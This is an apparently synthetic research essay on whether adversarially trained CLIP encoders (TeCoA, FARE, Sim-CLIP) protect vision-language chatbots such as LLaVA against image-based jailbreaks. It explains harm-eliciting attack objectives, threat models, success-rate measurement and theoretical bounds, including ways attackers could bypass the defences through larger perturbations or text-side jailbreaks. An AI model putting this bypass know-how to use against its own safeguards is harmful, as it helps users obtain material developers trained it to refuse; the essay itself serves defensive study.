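# Does robustness to generic perturbations transfer to goal-directed misuse attacks?

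## What a robustness claim covers, and how misuse attacks differ

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct results when someone has deliberately altered its input to make it fail. Most of what researchers know about it comes from image classifiers. A change to a photograph that no person would notice can make an accurate classifier assign the wrong label. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes adversarial training as the de facto standard defense. The developer alters training images to increase the model's error, then trains the model on them until it withstands the change. Language models raised a different concern, misuse attacks, in which people try to get material that developers have trained the model to refuse. The common form is the jailbreak, an input that gets past the refusal.

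Both problems arise in chatbots that accept images. These chatbots use a vision encoder, usually CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to turn each image into numbers the language model can process. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) replaced the encoder in LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with adversarially trained versions of CLIP. One of these, TeCoA, had been trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, correctly even when every pixel could change by up to 4 steps out of 255. Its training involved no harmful requests and no chatbot. Yet when they ran a jailbreak attack through the image input, LLaVA gave fewer harmful replies with TeCoA than with the original encoder, and they concluded that robust encoders help defend it against jailbreaks. The question is whether training against wrong labels explains this reduction,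 and how much of the reduction would remain against a different attacker.

### The parts of a threat model

The answer depends on who is attacking and how. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows, is allowed to change and can access. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into goals, capabilities and knowledge. A finer split into six parts suits this comparison, because a jailbreak can differ from TeCoA's training on nearly all of them.

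| Part | Meaning | In TeCoA's training | In a jailbreak by the chatbot's own user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack objective | The quantity the attacker tries to raise or lower | Error on the correct ImageNet label | Probability of a harmful reply |
| Perturbation set | All the altered inputs the attacker may use | Images close to a given photograph | Any image, any wording |
| Budget (ε) | The largest change the attacker may make | 2/255 or 4/255 per pixel | Often none |
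| Access | What the attacker can reach | The encoder's weights and gradients | Anything from a chat window to the full weights |
| Knowledge of the defence | Whether the attacker can design around it | Complete, since each attack uses the current encoder | Unknown, so a careful tester assumes it is complete |
| Test of success | The rule for deciding that an attempt worked | The label is wrong | The reply is harmful and usable |

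A robustness figure describes one setting of all six parts. Changing the attack budget alone changes the figure. Schlarmann and colleagues found that the TeCoA encoder with a training budget of 2/255 correctly labels 80.2% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, 62.3% under attack at 2/255 and 37.3% at 4/255. The attacker's access also affects the figure. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes, against an attacker who could use the network's gradients, and above 64% against weaker attackers without direct access.

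With language models, an attack's measured success rate can depend mostly on how success is judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried an attack that translates harmful requests into less common languages. The attack success rate was 96.0% when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. On one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed only translated the request back into English. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, warns against directly comparing success rates across threat models or objectives.

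Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack from outside a defence's stated threat model may be important research but does not break the defence, because the defence was never claimed to stop it. A successful jailbreak of LLaVA therefore does not refute TeCoA's claim about labels. It only weakens any broader confidence in TeCoA that someone based on that claim. They also think that a model that fails against small bounded changes, such as pixel perturbations, will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings, while a model that withstands them may still fail there.

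### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a contest between a developer and an attacker:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[W(\theta,x,y)\big],\qquad\text{where}\quad W(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is its correct label. Both are drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes. For images, this usually means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output gets further from $y$. The inner maximum $W$ is the loss when the attacker chooses the most damaging allowed change, and the developer solves the outer minimum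 by choosing parameters that make this loss as small as possible. Nobody can compute $W$ exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction of higher loss and returns to $\mathcal{S}$ whenever it leaves.

If the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no allowed attack fools the network. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the changes in $\mathcal{S}$ and the kind of error that $L$ measures.

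TeCoA illustrates how much $L$ can leave out. Its loss depends on the angle between CLIP's vector for the image and CLIP's vectors for the class names. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that the length of the image vector doesn't affect this angle, so training can let the length drift, but LLaVA uses the vector with its length intact. They were concerned about the quality of LLaVA's ordinary answers, but an attacker could in principle exploit the same gap, since a pixel change might alter what the language model receives without changing TeCoA's loss.

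### Three objectives over one perturbation set

Suppose the attacker's allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ stays fixed and only the goal varies. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines the two classic goals: causing any wrong label (an untargeted attack) and causing one chosen wrong label $y^{*}$ (a targeted attack). The harm-eliciting objective comes from *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023). In that objective, $h_1,\dots,h_m$ are harmful sentences, and $p(h_i\mid x+\delta)$ is the probability that the model writes $h_i$ given the altered image.

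| Attack | Objective | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | $\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ | Any label except $y$ |
| Targeted | $\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y^{*})$ | The label $y^{*}$ |
| Harm-eliciting | $\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(h_i\mid x+\delta)$ | A harmful reply to a request the model would otherwise refuse |

Adversarial training addresses the untargeted objective directly, because that objective is the inner maximization of the min-max problem. A classifier that withstands every untargeted attack in $\mathcal{S}$ also withstands every targeted attack in $\mathcal{S}$, because outputting $y^{*}$ instead of the correct label $y$ is already a misclassification.

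Label training has no comparable link to the harm-eliciting objective. The correct label $y$ no longer appears in the formula, and $p$ belongs to a language model that reads the encoder's output and writes text. The link is also missing for a targeted attack on a chatbot, where the attacker chooses a string of words in place of $y^{*}$. Label training may well limit what such attackers can do, but that effect has to be measured.

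An attacker trying to elicit harmful output also optimises a stand-in for the real goal. Qi and colleagues tuned an image to make 66 derogatory sentences more probable. When they paired the image with other harmful requests, the models complied with some that had no counterpart in those sentences. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) defined the real goal as finding an input that makes the model generate text that fails a toxicity check. Because that full test is awkward to optimise, they optimised for a harmful opening to the reply instead. A defence might therefore block one stand-in while attackers can still reach the goal through another.

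### What changes when the attacker wants misuse

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues distinguish a malicious user from a malicious third party. The third party plants an image or text that an honest person will later pass to the model, and has good reason to hide the change. Schlarmann and colleagues had this attacker in mind when they tested images that make LLaVA print a chosen sentence, and limiting the change to each pixel value to a few steps out of 255 is sensible there. A malicious user uploads the image themselves to get a harmful reply, so they have no need to hide the change, and a visibly scrambled image serves them as well as a clean one.

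Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, described a range of rules for attackers, from allowing only changes that a human cannot detect to allowing any input. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable and found no compelling example. One of their cases is spammers, who write messages from scratch and so have no original to stay close to. A jailbreaker is in much the same position and can reword the request or set it in a story. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, observe that researchers almost never limit the inputs an attacker can use against a language model, since any input might elicit a violation.

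Misuse is in one respect harder than attacking a classifier, which only requires a wrong label. A jailbreak achieves little unless the reply is both harmful and usable. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested usability by making models refuse mathematics and biology questions with known answers, then grading the answers that jailbreaks extracted. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while others cut it by as much as 92% relative to the same model without the refusals. Counting non-refusals can therefore overstate both the harm an attack does and the failure of a defence.

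### Measuring transfer

Robustness transfers when a defence protects against an attack it was not trained on. To study this, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained image classifiers against one kind of perturbation, such as bounded pixel shifts or elastic warping, and attacked them with others. The attacker's goal was always to make the classifier output a chosen wrong label. In the LLaVA case, both the perturbation and the attacker's goal change.

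Transfer of an attack, which is different from transfer of robustness, means that an input built against one model also works on another. Schlarmann and colleagues built images to spoil the captions of OpenFlamingo, a second vision-language model, and showed them to LLaVA, which has a different language model but the same original CLIP encoder. LLaVA's score on a standard caption metric fell from about 115 on unaltered images to 25.5. This kind of transfer helps attackers who don't have access to the model they want to attack. With robust encoders in place, the transferred images mostly failed. That is weak evidence that robustness has transferred, because a defence can stop images built against another model and still fail against images built to defeat it.

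Putting a number on transfer requires knowing how much harm the attack itself caused. Models give some harmful replies with no perturbation at all, and this is baseline harm. It can be large. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, cite a jailbreak study in which 31% to 52% of the unaltered prompts already counted as successes, depending on the model, in part because many of the prompts asked for nothing forbidden. Attack-caused harm is the harm under attack minus the baseline. The share of it that a defence removes is

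$$T = 1-\frac{\text{defended harm under attack}-\text{defended baseline}}{\text{undefended harm under attack}-\text{undefended baseline}}$$

A value of 1 means that the attack adds no harm with the defence in place, 0 means that it adds as much as before, and a negative value means that it adds more. In the LLaVA experiment, the model with its original encoder gave harmful replies to 12 of 40 prompts without an attack and to 36 under an attack with a budget of 64/255. With TeCoA the counts were 14 and 23, so $T = 1 - 9/24$, or about 0.63. Comparing only the counts under attack, 36 and 23, would give a reduction of just 36%, because those counts include harmful replies that LLaVA gives even without an attack. The estimate is rough because there are so few prompts. One more harmful reply under attack with TeCoA would lower it by about 0.04.

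The subtraction works only if the baseline gets as many attempts as the attack. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more varied, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though that study used a different judge.

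Judging errors don't change $T$ if they occur at the same rates in all four conditions. Suppose the judge, human or automated, flags a fraction $a$ of truly harmful replies and a fraction $b$ of harmless ones. The measured rate of harmful replies is then $b$ plus $(a-b)$ times the true rate. The added $b$ cancels in each subtraction, and the factor $(a-b)$ cancels in the ratio. Chouldechova and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that error rates are the same across conditions. Judges misread the safe replies of some models more often than those of others, and attacks that use gibberish may produce nonsensical replies that a judge mistakes for harmful ones.

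There are three competing views of results like the one from LLaVA. The first is that the protection is general, because attackers cannot exploit an encoder whose output barely changes, whatever their goal. The second is that adversarial training stops the kind of attack used in training, and that broader protection should not be claimed until it is tested. The third is that misuse does not depend on small input changes, so robustness to them leaves most jailbreak methods available.

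## The case for transfer: a stable representation blocks every goal

LLaVA's language model receives an image only as an embedding, the list of numbers that the vision encoder produces. An attacker who works through the image therefore has to change the embedding, whether the aim is a wrong label, a chosen sentence or a harmful reply. If no allowed change to the pixels moved the embedding, the language model would get the same input as from the unaltered image, and the attack would have no effect, whatever its goal. People who expect robustness to transfer extend this reasoning to small movements, arguing that when the embedding hardly moves, nothing computed from it should change much.

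In *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) hypothesised that Sim-CLIP, a CLIP encoder they had trained earlier, would resist jailbreaks. They reasoned that Sim-CLIP resists image attacks guided by a model's gradients, and many image jailbreaks also use gradients. A shared search method is a weak reason by itself, because a jailbreaker can follow the same gradients with a far larger budget. The argument from the embedding is stronger because it applies however the attacker finds the image, and it leads to a bound.

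### A bound on the attacker's gain

Let $\phi$ be the encoder, $x$ the unaltered image and $x'$ any altered image in the perturbation set. Fix one harmful request, and let the score $s(\phi(x))$ be the log-probability of a harmful reply minus the log-probability of a refusal. The model favours refusing while $s$ is below zero, so the attacker tries to push $s$ above zero. Suppose two things hold:

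- No allowed change moves the embedding further than $\Delta$, so $\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2\le\Delta$ for every allowed $x'$.
- The score changes by at most $K$ per unit of embedding movement, so $|s(u)-s(v)|\le K\|u-v\|_2$ for any two embeddings $u$ and $v$. The smallest such $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of $s$.

Substituting $u=\phi(x')$ and $v=\phi(x)$ gives

$$s(\phi(x'))-s(\phi(x))\ \le\ K\,\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2\ \le\ K\Delta .$$

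Let $m=-s(\phi(x))$ be the margin by which the model prefers to refuse when given the unaltered image. The attacker has to raise the score by at least $m$. If $K\Delta<m$, no image in the perturbation set can do this.

The attacker's goal affects only $K$ and $m$. If an attacker wants the model to print a chosen sentence, $s$ is the score for that sentence, with its own $K$ and $m$, but $\Delta$ stays the same because it depends only on the encoder and the perturbation set. A developer can therefore lower the upper bound for every goal by shrinking $\Delta$ once, without knowing what attackers will want.

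Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 4/255, trying to push each embedding as far as possible from original CLIP's embedding of the unaltered photograph. The average squared distance was 903.8 for original CLIP and 81.9 for FARE, an encoder they had trained to resist this. The square roots give typical movements of about 30 and 9. For illustration, let $m=4$, which makes a refusal about 55 times as probable as a harmful reply, and let $K=0.3$; both values are invented.

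| Encoder | Budget | $\Delta$ | $K\Delta$ | Does the bound rule out an attack when $m=4$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 4/255 | 30 | 9.0 | No |
| FARE | 4/255 | 9 | 2.7 | Yes |
| FARE | 5/255 | 11.3 | 3.4 | Yes |
| FARE | 6/255 | 13.5 | 4.1 | No |
| FARE | 16/255 | 36 | 10.8 | No |

With FARE at 4/255, a refusal stays at least 3.7 times as probable as a harmful reply. If the movement grows in proportion to the budget, as the rows for larger budgets assume, the guarantee ends just below 6/255, where $\Delta$ passes $m/K = 13.3$. An attack beyond that point may still fail, but the bound no longer guarantees that it will. In the jailbreak tests, FARE still reduced harmful replies at budgets many times larger than its training budget.

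### How TeCoA and FARE stabilise the encoder

TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, comes from Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. The developer first turns each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names into a short caption, "A photo of" followed by the name, and runs the captions through CLIP's text encoder, which stays fixed. This gives one vector $\psi(t_k)$ per class. The score of class $k$ for an image is the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding and that vector, $f_k(x)=\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))$. These scores enter the min-max problem through the usual classification loss, which is large when the correct class $y$ gets a low probability:

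$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{f_{y_i}(x')}}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000}e^{f_k(x')}}$$

This loss protects decisions among ImageNet classes. It doesn't directly limit $\Delta$, since an embedding can move far without changing the ranking of those 1,000 captions. It still improved robustness on other labels. Mao's team reported an average gain of more than 31 points in accuracy under attack across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked models at 4/255 on 13 datasets outside the training data, original CLIP averaged 0.0% accuracy and the TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255 averaged 31.9%. The protection therefore transferred to new tasks, although the attacker's goal was always a wrong label.

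Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE, short for fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings, to limit the movement itself. They keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{Org}}$, and use its embedding of the unaltered image as the target. The attack step searches for the allowed image whose embedding, under the encoder in training, lies furthest from that target. The training step then reduces the distance:

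$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\phi(x')-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x_i)\|_2^2$$

The formula contains no labels or captions. Training took two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

They expected this to protect every downstream task because each one starts from the embedding and the loss is not specific to any task. They also wanted developers to be able to swap the encoder into an existing chatbot without retraining the language model, which had been trained on the original embeddings. The same loss serves both purposes because the unaltered image is one of the allowed images. A small loss therefore keeps the embeddings of both the unaltered image and its attacked versions close to the unaltered image's original embedding. In terms of the bound, the defended model under attack stays close to the original model without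 an attack, and $m$ is the original model's margin.

For tasks that compare images with captions, they also proved that replacing one image embedding with another changes its cosine similarity to any caption by at most $2/\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2$ times the distance between the two embeddings. They used this result to show that FARE preserves ordinary accuracy, but it holds for any pair of embeddings, including those of a clean image and its attacked version. It is a $K\Delta$ bound with a known $K$, and it covers every possible caption instead of 1,000 class names.

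FARE stays much closer to the original CLIP than TeCoA does. With both trained at a budget of 4/255, the average squared distance from the original embedding was 47.6 for FARE and 292.7 for TeCoA without an attack, and 81.9 and 335.0 under attack. We can't tell from these figures how far an attack moves TeCoA's embedding from its own starting point. The unsquared distance could typically be anywhere from about 1 to 35. The two encoders performed about equally well in the jailbreak tests, so staying near the original embedding does not seem necessary for protection, though it clearly improves ordinary answers.

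Hossain and Imteaj used a related loss for Sim-CLIP+, their successor to Sim-CLIP. They pass the clean and the attacked image through the same encoder and maximise the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would score perfectly on this loss, with $\Delta=0$, but would be useless. To prevent that collapse, they hold one embedding fixed while adjusting the other, then swap the roles. FARE avoids the problem because its targets come from a frozen encoder that gives different images different embeddings.

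### What theory establishes about downstream tasks

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a version of this bound for a simple downstream model. An encoder $\phi$ feeds a single linear layer with weights $W$, so the output is $W\phi(x)$. They make three further assumptions. The loss changes by at most $C_1$ per unit change in the output, it always lies between 0 and $C_2$, and the $n$ test images are independent draws from the population of interest. Then, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

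$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}-\mathcal{L}\ \le\ A(W)\,C_1\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|<\varepsilon}\|\phi(x_i')-\phi(x_i)\|_2\ +\ C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}} .$$

The left side is the average loss under attack minus the average loss without one. $A(W)$ measures the size of the weights. For the usual classification loss, $C_1$ is 2 and $A(W)$ is the length of the longest row of $W$. The last term accounts for testing only a sample. With 10,000 images and $\rho=0.05$, it is about 1.4% of $C_2$. The proof uses a standard inequality to go from the population to the sample, then the limit on the loss to go from loss to output, and then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate the weights from the encoder. The result again has the form $K\Delta$, with $K=A(W)C_1$ and an average in place of the largest $\Delta$.

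Their second theorem concerns one image at a time. The predicted class $y$ cannot change if the embedding moves less than

$$\min_{j\ne y}\ \frac{|f(x)_y-f(x)_j|}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2},$$

where $f(x)_j$ is the output for class $j$ and $W_j$ is the row of weights behind it. This is $m/K$, and here anyone can compute both from the weights.

They call the average movement in the first theorem the adversarial sensitivity score. It needs neither labels nor a downstream task, so a developer can compute it in advance. To test whether it predicts transfer, they froze an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet and trained a new linear layer for each of three tasks without adversarial training. They then attacked the resulting models with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The score on ImageNet was 1.27.

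| New task | Sensitivity score | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Images the second theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (landscapes and buildings) | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (greyscale clothing) | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

Every image that met the theorem's condition withstood the attack. Almost all of the robustness transferred to Intel Image, but none transferred to Fashion-MNIST, where the encoder was about 42 times as sensitive as on ImageNet. The theorem held in both cases because it transfers only the stability the encoder has on the images it is given. Nern and colleagues attribute the loss to the difference between the training images and the new ones. This matters for misuse because a malicious user can start from an image that looks nothing like an ImageNet photograph.

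Freezing the encoder also affects robustness. Another test started from an encoder adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and used a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 42.2% with the encoder frozen and 3.9% after ordinary retraining of the whole network. With the ImageNet encoder, retraining instead raised accuracy under attack from about 16% to 38.4%. A developer who keeps training the encoder alongside a language model therefore can't rely on the old value of $\Delta$.

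Other theoretical work reaches similar conclusions in equally simple settings. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) assumes that inputs are sparse combinations of shared underlying features. When adversarial pretraining leads each hidden unit to respond to a single feature, a downstream model trained only on clean data inherits the robustness, even if its loss differs from the pretraining loss. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a new classification task from examples in their input. After adversarial pretraining, they stay robust on tasks they weren't pretrained on, without any change to their parameters. Both results strengthen the case that robustness can pass to new tasks, but the attacker in both still wants a classification error,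 and neither model writes text. A chatbot's language model is also a nonlinear model on top of the encoder, a case that Nern and colleagues note their theorems don't cover.

### Do the premises hold for a chatbot?

The measured value of 9 for FARE's $\Delta$ probably understates what an attacker can do. It is an average, whereas an attacker needs only one image that moves further. It also comes from a 100-step search, which may not find the worst image, and search length can matter a great deal. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make undefended LLaVA print chosen sentences at 2/255, they succeeded in 59.3% of cases with 500 steps and in every case with 10,000.

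What they measured also differs from what LLaVA uses. CLIP's encoder divides an image into patches and produces a vector for each patch, plus a summary vector called the class token. FARE's loss limits the movement of the class token only, while LLaVA uses the vectors for all the tokens, taken from the encoder's second-to-last layer. A stable class token doesn't guarantee stable patch vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues found that training on all the tokens brought no improvement, which suggests that the patch vectors also become stable in practice, but the bound requires a limit on the vectors that the language model receives.

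Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, replace the measurement with a proof. Their smoothed encoder $\hat\phi$ averages the embeddings of many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ added. If the total length of the attacker's change, over all pixels together, is at most $r$, then

$$\cos\big(\hat\phi(x'),\phi(x)\big)\ \ge\ 2\,\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S(x))-\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)-1$$

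whenever $\Phi^{-1}(\hat S(x))$ exceeds $r/\sigma$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\hat S(x)$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how well the original embedding survives random noise. The proof covers every attack within $r$, including ones nobody has invented.

The guaranteed range is small. With $\sigma=0.5$, the similarity for CLIP is guaranteed to stay above 0.5 for changes up to an average length of 0.101, or 0.455 with an extra module that removes noise and refines the embedding. Changing every pixel value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 4/255 produces a change of length about 6.1, more than 13 times the larger figure. A similarity of 0.5 also allows the embedding to turn by 60 degrees. Actual attacks did less damage than the proof allows for. With the extra module, 98% of CLIP embeddings stayed above 0.5 under a strong attack of length 2, and 58.2% did at length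 4. Xia and colleagues can extend their guarantee to classification and image search, where the last step is a simple comparison of vectors. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), current guarantees largely do not cover text generation and instruction-following.

The sensitivity $K$ is harder to control than $\Delta$. Language models use self-attention, in which each token's vector becomes a weighted mix of the others, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved that the standard form has no finite $K$ over all possible inputs, because one token's output can become arbitrarily sensitive as the other tokens' vectors spread further apart. Real models rescale their vectors before each attention layer, which keeps them within a fixed range where $K$ is finite. *How Smooth Is Attention?*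 (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) showed that, within such a range, the sensitivity of one layer grows at most with the square root of the number of tokens. In two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, it grew with the fourth root on ordinary text but reached the square-root rate on inputs built to raise it. Making the input 100 times longer would therefore multiply the sensitivity by about 3 on ordinary text and about 10 on the constructed inputs.

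Stacking layers multiplies these factors. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 145 million parameters while enforcing a provable limit on $K$. With the limit at 10, the model predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required a limit of $10^{264}$, and no encoder could make $\Delta$ small enough to offset that. Yet the limit describes a worst case that the network did not approach. Its largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. We therefore can't infer from the proven limits how sensitive a chatbot's refusals are. Long replies add to the difficulty, because the log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens. If the image can shift each token's log-probability by a given amount, it can shift that of a 100-token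 reply by up to 100 times as much.

The language model is the same whichever encoder feeds it, so even with $K$ unknown, reducing $\Delta$ from 30 to 9 lowers the upper bound on the attacker's gain by 70%, provided those figures hold for the vectors the model uses. This is a reason to expect some transfer to any goal the attacker pursues through small changes to an image, though the reduction falls well short of blocking every goal.

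An attacker can also avoid the protected encoder. LLaVA passes the user's words directly to the language model, so FARE has no effect on a jailbreak written in the request. Schlarmann and colleagues say the language side is unprotected. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder also needs its own adversarial training, which matters for systems that use CLIP to match images with written queries.

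Finally, a stable encoder helps only if the model already refuses the request. For the prompts behind LLaVA's baseline harm, $m$ is negative, so even an encoder with $\Delta=0$ would not help. The margin also varies between requests, and the attacker chooses the request. With $K$ at 0.3, a request that the model refuses by a margin of 1 instead of 4 loses its guarantee once the embedding can move 3.3 units. FARE's embedding moves about 9 units at the budget used to train it.

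## The case against transfer: robustness is specific to the attack trained on

Adversarial training reduces one loss over one set of allowed changes ($L$ and $\mathcal{S}$ in the min-max problem). Sceptics about transfer argue that a developer shouldn't count on protection against another goal or another kind of change, because any such protection is a side effect that may be large, small or negative. They expect a change in $L$ or $\mathcal{S}$ to break the protection, but their argument allows it to hold against a different search algorithm. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked an adversarially trained version of LLaVA at 8/255 with two search methods other than the usual one, and its scores were similar to those under the usual method.

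### A two-coordinate example

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.5. Before an attack, $x_1$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, and $x_2$ is always 0. The correct label is the sign of $x_1$. An encoder multiplies each number by a weight, so the embedding is $(a_1x_1,\ a_2x_2)$. The classifier outputs the sign of the first coordinate. A chatbot that shares the encoder gives a harmful reply whenever the second coordinate exceeds 3.

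As long as $a_1$ is positive, the classifier's accuracy under attack is 100%, because the attacker can at most move $x_1$ from 1 to 0.5, which doesn't change its sign. But if $a_2=10$, adding 0.5 to $x_2$ raises the second coordinate to 5, and the chatbot gives a harmful reply every time. The perturbation set and budget are the same in both cases, yet label robustness is perfect while $T$, the share of attack-caused harm that the defence removes, is 0.

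More adversarial training on labels wouldn't help. The classification loss depends on $a_1$ but not on $a_2$, so its gradient with respect to $a_2$ is zero. Training therefore leaves $a_2$ at 10, although any positive value up to 6 would have stopped the attack.

Real encoders don't divide their features this neatly. TeCoA's training on labels removed about 63% of the attack-caused harm in the LLaVA jailbreak test, so the features that affect labels and those that affect refusals presumably overlap considerably. The example also applies less well to FARE, whose loss penalises movement of the whole embedding. With $a_2=10$ the attack moves the embedding by 5 units, and FARE's training would shrink $a_2$ to reduce this movement.

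A sceptic of FARE therefore has to point to changes outside the training set $\mathcal{S}$. If FARE has reduced $a_2$ to 1, an attacker who can change $x_2$ by only 0.5 fails by a wide margin, but one who can change it by 4 succeeds again. The rest of the sceptics' case is mostly about this second problem, which is better supported by evidence.

### Why robustness to one change can exclude robustness to another

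A defence could fail to help against a new kind of change and still do no damage. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that the situation can be worse, because in some problems robustness to one kind of change makes a model vulnerable to another. Their data model has a label $y$, equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and $d+1$ input numbers:

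$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

The number $x_0$ usually equals the label, so it is a strong predictor. Each of the other numbers is a very weak predictor, because it is random noise with a small mean that has the same sign as the label. But there are many of them, so their sum also predicts the label well, and the constant $\alpha$ determines how well.

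Two attackers face this model. One may shift every number a little, by up to $2\eta$, which is the same kind of limit as a few steps out of 255 per pixel. The other may make large changes to a few numbers, as long as the sizes of all the changes add up to no more than 2. Take $d=10{,}000$, $\alpha=2$ and $p_0=0.95$, values chosen for illustration, so that $\eta=0.02$. Two simple classifiers then have these accuracies:

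| Classifier | No attack | Every number shifts by up to 0.04 | Changes add up to at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of $x_0$ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of $x_1+\dots+x_d$ | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

A shift of 0.04 is too small to flip $x_0$, but 10,000 such shifts move the sum by 400, from about 200 on the correct side to about 200 on the wrong side. The concentrated attack flips $x_0$ but barely changes the sum.

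No classifier can do well against both attacks. For an input with label $+1$, the small shifts leave $x_0$ usually at $+1$ but change the average of the other numbers to $-0.02$. For an input with label $-1$, the concentrated attack flips $x_0$, so that it is usually $+1$ too, and leaves the other numbers averaging $-0.02$. The two attacked inputs then follow the same distribution but have different correct labels, so any accuracy a classifier gains on one it loses on the other. Its error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs of attacks mutually exclusive perturbations, and they proved nearly the same result for small shifts paired with rotations and translations.

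They also warn that their distribution is much simpler than real data, so the theorem doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice. In experiments on CIFAR10 photographs, they found a milder conflict. A network trained on pixel shifts of up to 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy against those shifts. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, image by image, between pixel shifts and concentrated changes, and to 8.7% when the alternative was to rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and move it by up to 3 pixels. A network trained on rotations and translations had 0% accuracy against pixel shifts.

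But in one of their results, a network trained only on concentrated changes kept 53.4% accuracy against pixel shifts, while an undefended network kept none. Robustness can evidently transfer much more easily in one direction than in the other, so one successful transfer is little evidence that the reverse would work.

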